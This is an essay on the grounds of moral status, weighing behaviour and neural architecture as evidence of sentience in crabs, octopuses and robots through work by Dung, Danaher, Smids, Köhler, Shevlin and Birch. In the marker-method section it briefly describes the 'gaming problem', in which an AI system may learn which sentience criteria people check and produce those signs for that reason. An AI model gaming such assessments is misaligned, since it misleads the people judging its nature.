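# Behaviour and brain architecture as grounds for moral consideration

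## What makes a being matter and how we could tell

Moral consideration is the weight that people owe a being for its own sake when they decide how to treat it, and a being that is owed this weight has moral status. As van der Deijl (2025) points out in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, someone who smashes a radio may wrong its owner but does not wrong the radio. Someone who hurts a dog, however, wrongs the dog. Philosophers often explain the difference by sentience, the capacity for felt experience, above all experience that is good or bad for the one who has it. Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so people must infer whether a fish, an octopus or an insect has moral status from its behaviour and the organisation of its nervous system. Researchers disagree about how much either can show.

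In some fisheries, crews twist the claws off live edible crabs (*Cancer pagurus*) and throw the animals back into the sea. *Effects of Autotomy Compared to Manual Declawing on Contests between Males* (McCambridge, Dick and Elwood, 2016) compared males that had lost a claw this way with males that the researchers had induced to shed one themselves, a natural defence called autotomy, as the crabs competed with rivals for females. The crabs with a twisted-off claw touched the wound more often, using the remaining claw or the front walking legs. Both groups had lost a claw, so the loss alone does not explain the difference. Some of the crabs with a twisted-off claw also shuddered on touching the wound, and some held the remaining claw over it. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021) describes this shielding as happening when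 an intact crab confronted them. The researchers counted only the touching, and *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) treats the shielding and shuddering as credible anecdotes from qualified observers.

Scientists have drawn different conclusions from behaviour of this sort. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), written to advise on British animal welfare law, expresses high confidence that declawing causes suffering. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (2024) reports that crabs injected with acid in one leg directed responses at that leg. It calls the responses consistent with pain but claims no more, on the grounds that nobody can prove pain in an animal that does not speak. People might also disagree about what would settle whether a declawed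 crab deserves moral consideration. One person might point to the guarding, another to the crab's nerves, and a third might want to know whether it hurts and treat everything else as evidence.

### Ground and epistemic criterion

Those answers belong to two separate questions. The ground of moral consideration is the property that makes a being deserve it. An epistemic criterion is an observable feature that people use to judge whether the ground is present. Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status*, explains the distinction with water. A liquid is water because it is H2O, but people usually recognise water because it is clear and has no taste or smell. In the crab's case, pain is a candidate for the ground, while the guarding is a candidate for the criterion, since hardly anyone thinks that the guarding itself makes the crab matter.

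Sentientism is the common view of what makes a being matter morally. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, states it as the principle that "all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration", and traces it to Peter Singer and to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 proposed asking whether animals can suffer. The usual argument is that a being capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences has a life that can go better or worse for it, and so has interests. The argument also relies on the premise, which DeGrazia (2020) assumes in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, that having interests is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. Dung admits that sentientism rests more on a deep-seated intuition than on argument. Its firmest part is that when a creature feels bad, others always seem to have some reason to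 help it.

Some critics deny that sentience is necessary for moral status, and hold that agency, the pursuit of one's own good, can also ground it. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of the evening primrose, which makes its nectar sweeter within three minutes of exposure to a recording of a flying bee. He doubts that plants feel anything, but rejects the idea that the good an organism seeks is inherently different in kind when the organism has no feelings. Other critics deny that sentience is sufficient. Shelly Kagan imagines a creature whose only experience is an occasional sensation of blue, and suggests that this may not be enough for moral status.

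Kagan's doubt is about experience that is neither good nor bad, so it gives no reason to disregard a crab in pain. The dispute over agency would matter a good deal if the crab turned out to feel nothing, because a sentientist would then deny it moral consideration and a defender of agency might not.

### The epistemic objection

Several writers argue that even if sentience is the ground of moral consideration, it cannot be the criterion, because nobody can detect it. This epistemic objection has the following steps.

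People need to decide now which beings have moral status, because they already treat many beings in ways that would be gravely wrong if those beings had it.

Premise 2: A criterion is useless unless people can find out whether a being meets it.

Premise 3: For many animals, and for artificial systems, nobody can reliably find out whether they are sentient, and this will not change soon.

Conclusion: People should stop using sentience as the criterion and adopt one that they can apply.

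The support for premise 3 is that researchers disagree about which beings are conscious. Dung cites some who restrict consciousness to humans and perhaps apes, others who extend it to many invertebrates, and a few who find it almost everywhere. Much of this disagreement concerns metaphysics and method, so more data may not end it. Researchers have proposed different things to assess instead of consciousness. Marian Dawkins would have welfare scientists study whether an animal is healthy and gets what it wants, which they can measure without mentioning consciousness. Henry Shevlin would ask how many psychological capacities a being shares with those whose moral status people already accept. John Danaher would ask whether it behaves roughly as they do, a position known as ethical behaviourism.

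Dung replies that the objection confuses what makes a being matter with how we could tell. We can't infer anything about what that property is from how hard it is to detect. If no one could analyse the chemistry of any liquid, water would still be H2O. Sentientism is an ethical claim, and people test it by comparing imagined cases with and without consciousness. They can do this without being able to detect consciousness in real animals such as crabs.

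Dung presents a dilemma for any criterion F proposed to replace sentience. If F reliably tracks sentience, then it is a way of measuring sentience, and premise 3 is false. If it does not, then F does not track moral status either, because on the sentientist assumption sentience and moral status always go together. So uncertainty can affect how people apply the criterion of sentience, but it can never justify a criterion independent of sentience. Dung thinks that if sentience really were undetectable, the rational response would be despair.

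The argument is a little hasty in the second half of the dilemma, where Dung begins with an F that does not *reliably* track sentience and continues as though F did not correlate with it at all. Most real evidence correlates with sentience without tracking it reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of sentient species and 40 per cent of non-sentient species guard their wounds. Someone who gave the crab a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, and then learned that it guards its wounds, should raise that to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46 per cent. Guarding would then be a poor detector of sentience but still a marker, a feature whose presence raises the probability of sentience without proving it.

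The objection still fails despite this gap, because the guarding counts only as evidence of sentience, as Dung maintains. But premise 3 can still hold too, since 46 per cent is not knowledge. The mistake is to infer from our inability to reliably detect sentience that we need another kind of criterion. People can act on probabilities, for instance by taking precautions, and Dung himself later reasons in degrees of belief.

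Danaher allows that sentience may be the ultimate ground of our duties. His rule about behaviour then becomes a claim about evidence for sentience, and its merits depend on how good that evidence is. Shevlin also argues that because people are unsure what the ground is, they should prefer a criterion that suits several candidates. Dung accepts this uncertainty as a legitimate reason for a broader criterion, but adds that such a criterion would have to track sentience along with the other candidates, which is impossible if the epistemic objection is right.

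### Pain and nociception

Most of the evidence about the crab concerns pain, and nociception, which is simpler, is easy to mistake for it. *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, a 2026 study of Norway lobsters, gives the standard definition of nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", where noxious means harmful or potentially harmful to tissue. That definition does not include feeling, whereas the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an aversive sensory and emotional experience of the kind that tissue damage typically causes.

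Touching a hot stove shows the difference between nociception and pain. Nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals, set off a reflex that pulls the hand away. Crump and colleagues stress that the person feels pain only after the hand starts to move. The pain therefore does not cause the withdrawal, even though the person certainly feels it. An animal that jerks a limb away from heat has likewise shown only nociception. DeGrazia treats nociception, or something that works like it, as ordinarily necessary for pain but never sufficient.

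Passantino and colleagues also quote Robert Elwood's definition of pain, devised for experiments, as a non-reflexive response to a noxious stimulus that alters future behaviour. Researchers can measure such a response, but the definition is an epistemic criterion in the terms used above. Even if a crab met it, someone could still ask whether the crab feels anything, which is what a sentientist needs to know.

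There is now fairly direct evidence of nociception in crabs. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* (2024) describes what its authors believe are the first recordings of such responses in living crabs. After the researchers applied pressure or acetic acid to shore crabs, signals travelled from soft tissues to the central nervous system. Where the signals go next is less clear. Two years earlier, Crump and colleagues had very high confidence that crabs have brain regions that combine information from several senses, but low confidence that nociceptors connect to those regions, only because they had found no study that traced the pathway.

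### Circuits

Whether a harmful signal stops at a reflex or goes further depends on neural architecture, meaning which groups of neurons connect to which, in what direction and order, and what computations those connections allow. In a simple circuit of three neurons, neuron A, in a leg, fires when something damages the tissue. It excites neuron B, and B excites neuron C, which makes a muscle pull the leg back. If a signal takes one time step to pass from one neuron to the next and A fires once at step 0, B fires at step 1, C fires at step 2, and then activity in the circuit stops. This is feedforward processing, which runs one way from input to output.

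If C also connects back to B, and B fires whenever A or C excites it, a single pulse from A produces the same events up to step 2. But C then excites B again at step 3, B excites C at step 4, and the two keep each other firing long after the damage, until something interrupts them. Processing is recurrent when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. The returning signal can suppress as well as excite. If C instead silences B for one step each time it fires, and A fires without pause, B fires for two steps, is silent for two and repeats, although its input from A never changes. In both recurrent versions, B's activity depends partly on what the circuit was doing a moment before, whereas in the feedforward version it depends only on A.

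All three circuits pull the leg back at step 2. An observer who saw only that first movement could not tell which circuit the animal had.

Few researchers would look for feeling in a loop of three cells, and those who tie feeling to recurrence mean larger and more specific loops. Crustacean brains do contain recurrent pathways. Crump and colleagues report that in the Australian freshwater crayfish, a region called the accessory lobe receives visual and tactile information from the protocerebrum, the foremost part of the brain, along with information about smell from elsewhere, and sends signals back to the protocerebrum.

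### Three ways to infer a feeling

People who attribute pain to the crab, or refuse to, rely on one of three kinds of inference, and often on a mixture.

*Analogy* starts from one's own case. When I am injured, I feel pain and cradle the injury. A crab also cradles its injury, so it probably feels pain too. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare*, finds that most of the early reviews of pain in invertebrates rely on this argument. He also recounts Chris Sherwin's 2001 complaint that scientists are illogical to accept the argument for vertebrates but reject it for invertebrates. However, similar behaviour is evidence of pain only if pain causes that behaviour in humans, and it doesn't cause a person to pull their hand away from a hot stove. The argument also generalises from a single case, one's own.

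*Inference to the best explanation* asks which hypothesis best accounts for everything observed, whether or not the animal resembles a human. DeGrazia thinks we know that other people have minds in this way, because minds best explain their behaviour, given that they belong to our species and have brains like ours. For the declawed crab, there are at least three hypotheses: a plain reflex, an elaborate protective routine without feeling, and pain. A reflex poorly explains repeated touching of one particular spot. The unfelt routine is harder to dismiss. Crump and colleagues accept that any set of behavioural and neural findings could conceivably occur without sentience. DeGrazia replies only that, given enough kinds of evidence, it is less reasonable to believe that sentience is absent than that it is present.

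The strength of that reply depends on whether feeling does something for an animal that an unfelt process could not. If pain makes an animal better at weighing an injury against other needs, for example, then the pain hypothesis predicts behaviour that its rival does not, and experiments can favour it. If an unfelt process could do everything equally well, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, and the reason to prefer the pain hypothesis has to come from elsewhere, such as the animal's kinship with animals already known to feel. DeGrazia declines to rely on any account of what consciousness is for, so his case depends on background evidence of that kind. Crump and colleagues instead choose their behavioural markers by asking what sentience plausibly does for an animal.

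*Derivation from a theory of consciousness* starts with a general claim about what feeling requires, such as a certain kind of circuit, and then checks the animal for it. If the circuit is necessary for feeling, scientists can rule out animals that lack it, but they can't conclude that animals with it feel. If it is sufficient but may not be necessary, they can conclude that animals with it feel, while animals without it remain undecided. Deciding every case would take a theory that gives a condition both necessary and sufficient, and no such theory is generally accepted. Dung therefore uses the theories more loosely, treating the integration of information from many sources as a hint of feeling because several of them count it in a system's favour.

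Derivation uses anatomy instead of resemblance, but it still involves guesswork, as the other two methods do. Researchers must first test the theory on humans, relying on what their subjects report. Crump and colleagues point out that even in humans, private experience is accessible only through indirect signs such as these reports. A report of pain is evidence of pain only for someone who already accepts that the speaker feels things, and that acceptance is itself an inference to the best explanation. Anyone who judges from a crab's circuits whether it feels anything makes the same assumption about humans, and also assumes that what holds for human brains holds for crabs.

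## The view that similar behaviour is enough

Scientists test theories of consciousness on humans by relying on what people say they feel, and speech is a kind of behaviour. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, uses this dependence to argue that if a being behaves much like another whose moral status people already recognise, they should give it the same status. He developed this position, which he calls ethical behaviourism, for robots, but the reasoning applies to any being, and he illustrates it with animals that cry out when hurt.

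Danaher starts with a public dispute over Saudi Arabia's decision in October 2017 to grant citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face and voice made by Hanson Robotics. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, mocked the decision by announcing that she was putting her smartphone in a dress and teaching it to walk. Her joke implies that no performance, however lifelike, can give a machine moral status. Danaher thinks that performance is the right thing to examine and that a good enough one can give a machine moral status, though he doesn't claim that Sophia's was good enough.

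### From behaviour to moral status

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can directly observe in another being the properties that might ground moral status, such as sentience, sophisticated thought or personhood.
2. People can only infer these properties from behaviour.
3. People cannot have a duty to apply a test that they have no way of carrying out.
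4. So behaviour that consistently indicates such a property is sufficient justification for ascribing moral status.
5. If certain behaviour justifies ascribing moral status to one being, roughly equivalent behaviour justifies ascribing it to another, unless people are willing to stop relying on that behaviour in both cases.
6. Therefore, people should give a being the same moral status as any recognised being to which it is roughly performatively equivalent.

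Rough performative equivalence is Danaher's term for one entity consistently behaving much as another does. The match need only be rough because no two humans behave exactly alike. Danaher holds that matching a being with moral status is sufficient for having that status but not necessary, so an entity that behaves like nothing familiar might still have moral status on other grounds.

Danaher's argument concerns what justifies people in ascribing moral status, and it leaves open what gives a being that status. It treats behaviour as an epistemic criterion, though an unusually powerful one. Danaher distinguishes his view from that of philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, who held that talk of beliefs and other mental states is shorthand for talk of behaviour. His own view doesn't require anyone to deny that inner states exist.

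Danaher would treat a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that looks and acts human but feels nothing, exactly like a human. When a reviewer asked about a *confirmed* zombie, he replied that there could be no such thing, because no evidence could be strong enough to undermine the behavioural evidence. That claim is much stronger than premises 1 to 3 support. They show that people can't do without behavioural evidence, but not that nothing else they learn could count against it. Most of the criticism of Danaher concerns this gap.

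In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible AI systems deserve consideration similar to a human's, since they need not differ from humans in any relevant way. Danaher objects that this focus on differences encourages people to search more for evidence against a being's moral status than for evidence in its favour, so he puts similarities first.

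### What counts as behaviour, and how much is enough

Danaher uses "behaviour" broadly to cover every pattern an outside observer can record, including the functional operations of the brain. He includes these because scientists can observe brain activity but not mental states, and because they learn what the activity means from behaviour in the ordinary sense. For example, they find out which activity goes with pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they are feeling.

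On this definition of behaviour, someone who searches a crab's brain for recurrent loops is studying its behaviour. Danaher therefore disagrees with people who trust neural architecture about which evidence comes first. He gives ordinary behaviour "epistemic primacy" because it is what justifies scientists in linking any brain state with feeling.

I'm not sure that this makes behaviour decisive. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before chemists could analyse it, and they came to trust chemical analysis because it agreed with those signs in clear cases. Yet chemists can now use it to show that a yellow lump is pyrite. Similarly, if a measure of brain activity proved reliable in people who can speak, we might trust it over appearances in another being. Danaher can fairly reply that neuroscience is a long way from providing such a measure, and he calls the present understanding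 of how brain states relate to sentience "pretty iffy".

Danaher doesn't fix how much similarity people should demand, but he compares two thresholds. To cross the high one, a robot would have to behave like a competent adult human, though it would not need to sweat or scratch its nose. This might amount to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation convinces people that it is human. A high threshold would guard against the human habit of seeing minds in lifeless things. To cross the low one, a robot would have to behave like animals with limited behaviour, such as chickens and mice, or like people with severe and permanent disabilities, whose moral status is not in doubt. Danaher thinks robots might soon cross the low threshold, or might already have crossed it when he wrote, but he adds that careful study could show otherwise.

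Danaher is not entirely satisfied with either threshold but leans towards the low one, because he thinks it worse to exclude a being that deserves consideration than to include one that doesn't. Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, points out that mistaken inclusion can do harm too. People might give a robot care that another human needed, or even risk their lives to save it.

Either threshold also requires someone to choose which behaviours to compare, and tests of animal pain depend on choosing well. A crab's response to a wound may be relevant to whether it feels pain, but its sideways walk is not.

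### Danaher's replies to his critics

One objection to this view is that robots are made of the wrong material. Danaher asks readers to imagine learning from a medical test that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is still loving and supportive, and it would be cruel to withdraw their moral status because of the test. The example is a persuasive argument against the view that only carbon-based beings can matter. But many people worry that robots are manufactured to seem loving, and the example doesn't address this worry because nobody manufactured the spouse that way.

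Michael Hauskeller argues that if engineers programmed a robot to act as it does, the programming explains its actions, and people have no good reason to read anything morally significant into them. Danaher answers that humans can also be products of design. Parents may one day choose their children's genes, and no one would think less of the children for it. He adds that evolution is a sort of design process, which some engineers imitate.

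Another objection is that a robot's performance is deceptive. Danaher responds with the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend sprinting down the street the next day, you have reason to think the limp was fake, but not if the friend limps everywhere and complains to everyone. Danaher says we judge both cases by whether the behaviour is consistent, and should judge robots the same way.

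But if the friend limped consistently for a month and you then found a contract in which a theatre company promised to pay for the limping, you would doubt that the friend was in pain. Danaher could count signing the contract as more of the friend's behaviour. He could hardly count a robot's blueprints as the robot's behaviour, because they record what its makers did.

Danaher also considers whether several differences could matter together even if none matters alone. He finds it mysterious how morally irrelevant differences could add up to a relevant one. That is a fair answer if the differences are meant as grounds of moral status, but weak pieces of evidence do add up. If five independent clues are each twice as likely when a being feels nothing as when it feels something, together they favour the absence of feeling by 32 to 1 (2⁵). Danaher anticipates a version of this point and replies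 that performative equivalence would outweigh everything else. That depends on how strong the behavioural evidence is, which is the subject of Smids's main criticism.

### A robot dog that screams

Smids first asks what kind of inference ethical behaviourism involves. Danaher appeals to analogy, but Smids thinks this would make the view too weak, since analogies give only moderate support to their conclusions. Relying on analogy would also miss some cases. A robot might search for food like a hamster, roar like a lion when hit and wag its tail like a dog when spoken to kindly. It would not be roughly equivalent to any animal, but if a robot dog with the same processing capacities has moral status, this robot surely does too.

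Smids therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation. When someone hits a dog, it screams, shrinks away and later avoids that person, and the best explanation is that it felt pain. Its moral status must then be inferred from the pain, because having moral status doesn't make a dog scream. Anyone who makes this inference needs a view about which property grounds moral status, or they couldn't explain why screaming is relevant and sweating is not. On this reading, Danaher cannot in practice stay neutral about what that property is.

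If the aim is to explain behaviour, there is no reason to ignore other evidence that bears on the explanation. A sophisticated robot dog screams and shrinks away when someone hits it. It may do so because it feels pain, or because its makers designed it to simulate a dog in pain. Smids thinks the second explanation is far better. He argues that in this case people know of a good explanation that involves no feeling. Danaher's reply about designed children doesn't answer this argument, because Smids doesn't claim that manufactured things can never have moral status.

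Suppose you initially think an animal is 50 per cent likely to be able to feel pain, and that it would scream when hit 90 per cent of the time if it could and 10 per cent of the time if it couldn't. Hearing it scream should raise your estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. A robot programmed to scream when hit will do so equally often whether or not it feels anything. If it screams 90 per cent of the time either way and your initial estimate is again 50 per cent, hearing it scream should leave that estimate unchanged.

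The robot's design makes its scream uninformative about whether it feels pain, but doesn't show that it feels nothing. Smids goes further and calls it nearly certain that the robot isn't sentient. He argues that nobody has any idea how to build a machine that feels pain, and that the feeling would complicate the design without improving the robot's outward performance. He adds that the robot lacks the nerves and brain that allow real dogs to feel pain, which makes it less likely to be sentient even before anyone considers the scream.

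These claims could fail for other machines. Smids concedes that it may be impossible, or very hard, to build something that behaves exactly as if it were self-aware but isn't. Danaher notes that machine learning can produce robots whose behaviour serves no purpose their makers clearly had in mind. In such cases a critic would need another explanation of the behaviour, such as that language models imitate human speech.

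Crabs have no designer, so Smids's rival explanation doesn't apply to them, but their protective behaviour might have evolved without feeling. Smids trusts the inference from behaviour to pain in dogs partly because dogs share an evolutionary ancestry with humans and have sufficiently similar brains. These reasons must give weaker support in the case of crabs, whose brains are much less like ours, but they still give some. Smids cites Jeff Sebo's judgement that we should be more confident that a lobster is sentient than that a functionally identical robot is.

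### Moral status on the cheap

Part of the appeal of Danaher's rule is that people could apply it without settling what a mind is. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that this advantage is illusory. He adapts a thought experiment by Ned Block. At any moment a person can distinguish only finitely many inputs and respond in finitely many ways, so in principle someone could list every possible input and output in a human life. A "Blockhead twin" looks like a particular human, and a chip inside it controls its behaviour by following that human's list. It behaves as the human does but seems to have no mind. If a falling boulder threatened both, Köhler thinks you should clearly save the human.

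Köhler acknowledges that Danaher can avoid this problem, because Danaher defines behaviour broadly enough to include the workings of the brain, and nothing in the chip matches those. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Danaher's suggestion that functional brain states probably make no critical moral difference. It also makes his rule agree with functionalism, the theory that mental states consist in their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another.

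Köhler describes a Global Brain to show that the agreement is not a coincidence. Everyone on Earth plays the part of one neuron by phoning other people according to a list of instructions, though he admits that there are too few people for this. The network is organised like a human brain and controls a robot body. People who think it has no mind will also think it has no moral status, whereas functionalists who think it has a mind will see a real dilemma in choosing between shutting it down and killing a human. A rival theory, teleo-functionalism, holds that mental states depend on a history of natural selection. If that theory is true, Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has no mental states, and Köhler expects that people who believed this would not give him the moral status of a human. In both cases, people's judgements about moral status depend on their judgements about the mind.

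Danaher could object that nobody will ever meet a Blockhead twin, so a rule for practical decisions can ignore such creatures. Even if only ten different inputs were possible each second, a list covering every sequence in a single minute would need 10⁶⁰ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. However, this objection amounts to the claim that, among things that could actually exist, those that behave like humans probably have minds like humans. That may well be true, but it is a claim about minds, so Danaher would be conceding what Köhler set out to prove. Köhler makes the same point about the more modest view that behaviour is good but fallible evidence, which rests on the assumption that the signs of a mind in familiar beings are also signs of one in unfamiliar beings.

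### Comparing cognitive mechanisms

An alternative is to compare how beings process information. Shevlin's *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) considers five possible criteria for machines: intuitive judgement, intelligence, desires and autonomous behaviour, evidence of sentience, and behavioural equivalence. Shevlin prefers a modified version of the last, the cognitive equivalence strategy. Under this strategy, an artificial system counts as a psychological moral patient, roughly a being that matters because of its psychology, to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals and other beings that already count.

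The proposals differ in how they would treat two calculators, one that multiplies and one that looks up stored answers for every pair of numbers up to 100. Both give the same answers to those problems, so a test based only on those answers would treat them as equivalent. Shevlin's test would not, because they work differently. A Blockhead twin would fail Shevlin's test for the same reason, and we could say so without stretching the meaning of "behaviour".

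Danaher replied in 2021, in *What Matters for Moral Status*, that people know about cognitive organisation only through behaviour. The example of the calculators partly supports him, since asking both for 101 times 101 would reveal which one has the stored answers. Psychologists similarly infer how an animal remembers something from what it does in a new situation. But an engineer could also find the stored answers by opening the case. Danaher's broad definition of behaviour would include even what the engineer sees inside, which makes the two proposals hard to distinguish. Shevlin had already suggested that Danaher might accept explanations in terms of mechanisms and merely restate them as predictions about behaviour. In that case they would disagree about little, and "ethical behaviourism" would be a misleading name.

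Shevlin's version still differs somewhat in practice because it requires people to look for the mechanism even when the behaviour already matches, which seems to me the better instruction. Its weakness is that "the same mechanism" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Shevlin's 2024 paper *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status* describes a similar difficulty for theories of consciousness, which include very different ranges of beings depending on how much detail the theories specify. Many animals may share the mechanism if it is any process that weighs an injury against other needs, but few will if the process must also run on circuits like those of mammals.

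### Three claims that cannot all be true

Shevlin's 2024 paper also presents a puzzle that helps to sort these positions. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, report it, the puzzle consists of three claims:

- Consciousness does not reduce to dispositions to behave in certain ways.
- Moral consideration requires consciousness.
- Behavioural equivalence to a recognised moral patient is enough for like consideration.

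Suppose something behaves just like a dog but is not conscious, as the claim that consciousness is distinct from behaviour seems to allow. Its behaviour entitles it to the same moral consideration as a dog, but its lack of consciousness rules that out. This is a contradiction only if such a thing is possible, which is slightly more than the claim says, because two distinct things can still always occur together.

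Howells-Whitaker and Lazar credit this inconsistent triad to Shevlin, who calls the claims "individually appealing but collectively inconsistent". Köhler had used his Blockhead twin example to show much the same conflict a year earlier, though he didn't arrange it as three claims.

A behaviourist of Ryle's kind would deny that consciousness is more than dispositions to behave, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that moral consideration requires consciousness. They draw on John Rawls, for whom a person is a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argue that a machine without any experience could in principle have both, although they doubt that current systems do. Their argument does not extend to crabs, which presumably have neither. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defends, with some qualifications, the view that moral consideration requires consciousness,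 but he denies that the experience has to feel good or bad.

Smids rejects the claim that behavioural equivalence is enough, except among humans. Shevlin's cognitive equivalence strategy is also incompatible with that claim, because it requires shared mechanisms as well. In the 2024 paper, however, he declines to say which of the three claims should be rejected, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar.

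Danaher defends the claim about behaviour without taking a position on the other two. Someone could accept all three without contradiction by reading the claim about behaviour as he does, as a claim about justification. People may be justified in giving moral consideration to something that is not in fact owed it, just as a shopkeeper may be justified in accepting a banknote that turns out to be forged. But they are justified only as long as they have no reason to suspect they are mistaken, and anyone who knows how Smids's robot dog was built has such a reason.

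Danaher writes in a footnote that sentience could ground moral status only if some outward sign made it knowable. But Dung's point about water applies here too. If a crab matters because it feels pain, it would still matter if it never showed that pain.

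## Comparing animal behaviour with human behaviour in pain

If an animal can be in pain without showing it, its behaviour is at most evidence of pain, and researchers need a way to judge how good that evidence is. In *Evaluating animal consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) propose what they call the marker method. Researchers pick one kind of experience, such as pain, identify the behaviour and anatomy that go with it in humans, and check whether another species has the same features. Similar behaviour can count as evidence, they say, when "the best explanation for these behaviours in humans involves conscious experience" (quoted in York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*).

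Pain doesn't cause people to pull their hands off a hot stove, so a similar movement in a crab isn't a marker of pain. But someone who limps for a week on a sprained ankle usually limps because it hurts, so similar behaviour in a crab is a better candidate. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, describes shore crabs that rubbed one claw, and used it less in walking, after researchers injected it with the irritant formalin.

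Danaher's rule compares whole beings, so it is not much help with a crab or an octopus, which behaves very little like a human or a dog. The marker method can use a single similarity. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because a marker only raises the probability of feeling. Andrews and colleagues use the example of language to show why markers need caution. In humans, language is a marker of certain conscious thoughts and emotions, but large language models produce it by simulating human conversation, so language alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in a non-human system. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls the general difficulty the gaming problem. An AI system or its designer may learn which features people count as criteria and produce them for that reason. Birch would discount any marker that someone may have gamed, but gaming is not a concern with crabs.

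Several markers of pain provide less evidence together if they overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a species a 10 per cent chance of feeling pain, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each of three markers is twice as common in animals that feel pain as in those that don't. If the markers are independent, finding all three multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, giving 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. If two of the markers are actually the same ability, the odds rise only to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. LSE's *invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023) says that the more indicators researchers find, the higher the probability of sentience, but this is true only if the additional indicators provide new information.

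### The lists of criteria

Researchers have drawn up several lists of markers for pain. A working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published seven criteria in 1991, with vertebrates in mind, and Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published 17 in 2014. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* summarises the 17. A harmful event should produce neural, physiological and behavioural responses, and the animal should afterwards avoid the source of harm and protect itself. Its motivation should also change, so that it prefers a different place, for example, and either gives itself pain relief or accepts a disadvantage to get it.

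Passantino and colleagues judged that decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and prawns, met 14 of the 17 criteria. Nobody had tested decapods for the other three: self-administering pain relief, accepting a disadvantage to obtain it, and relief learning.

The total of 14 is less impressive than it seems. Schnell, Browning and colleagues object in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that Sneddon's list counts similar behaviours separately. For instance, it has separate entries for self-administering pain relief and giving something up to obtain it, though both show that an animal values the relief. They add that an animal could meet the criterion of moving away from a noxious stimulus by reflex alone.

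The eight criteria that Birch, Schnell and others devised for the British government in 2021 avoid some of this overlap. The first four are neural and the last four behavioural, although researchers often test the fourth by checking whether a drug changes an animal's behaviour. The table shows how confident Birch and colleagues were that three groups of animals met each criterion.

| Criterion | Kind | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives |
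|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Neural | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Neural | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Neural | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Responses to harm that change with the body's own neurotransmitters or with drugs such as painkillers | Neural | High | Very high | Low |
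| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | Behavioural | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 6. Flexible protection of the injured spot | Behavioural | Very high | Very high | High |
| 7. Associative learning about harm | Behavioural | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Valuing painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | Behavioural | High | Very low | Very low |

Very high confidence means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. High confidence means the reviewers were convinced, though some reasonable doubt remained. Medium confidence means they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. Low and very low confidence mean the evidence is thin, poor or missing, so a low score doesn't suggest that the animals lack the feature.

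To grade the overall evidence, the reviewers counted the criteria they had high or very high confidence that an animal met. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown or unlikely. Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, and hermit crabs and their relatives three.

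Birch and colleagues checked the list against easier cases. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any. The second result follows partly from how the reviewers chose the criteria, because they picked behavioural ones that they thought would require centralised processing, and these animals have no central nervous system.

Counting criteria is also open to criticism. The reviewers thought that an animal valuing pain relief was compelling evidence on its own, and that nociceptors were only a small part of any case, yet each adds one to the total. They declined to assign numerical weights because these would be somewhat arbitrary, but counting every criterion equally is also a weighting and seems no less arbitrary.

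Elwood avoids scores and puts behaviour first. He argues that if an animal changes its response to harm according to its other needs, it must have neural machinery that combines information about both, even if no one has traced it. If he is right, the low scores that crabs received for neural pathways matter less than the experiments on their behaviour.

### Hermit crabs under electric shock

Hermit crabs (*Pagurus bernhardus*) live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to those of others. In experiments published in 2009, Elwood and Appel gave crabs electric shocks on the abdomen inside their shells. Crabs in less preferred shells left at lower voltages than crabs in preferred shells. When all the crabs received the same voltage, those in less preferred shells were more likely to leave.

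If leaving were a fixed reflex, the same shock should produce the same response in any shell, so the experiments are good evidence against that explanation. The results could also arise because the two kinds of shell let different amounts of current reach the crab. Shocked crabs were later found to be less likely to leave when the water carried the odour of a predator as well. An odour should hardly affect the current, so a difference in current is less likely to be the full explanation.

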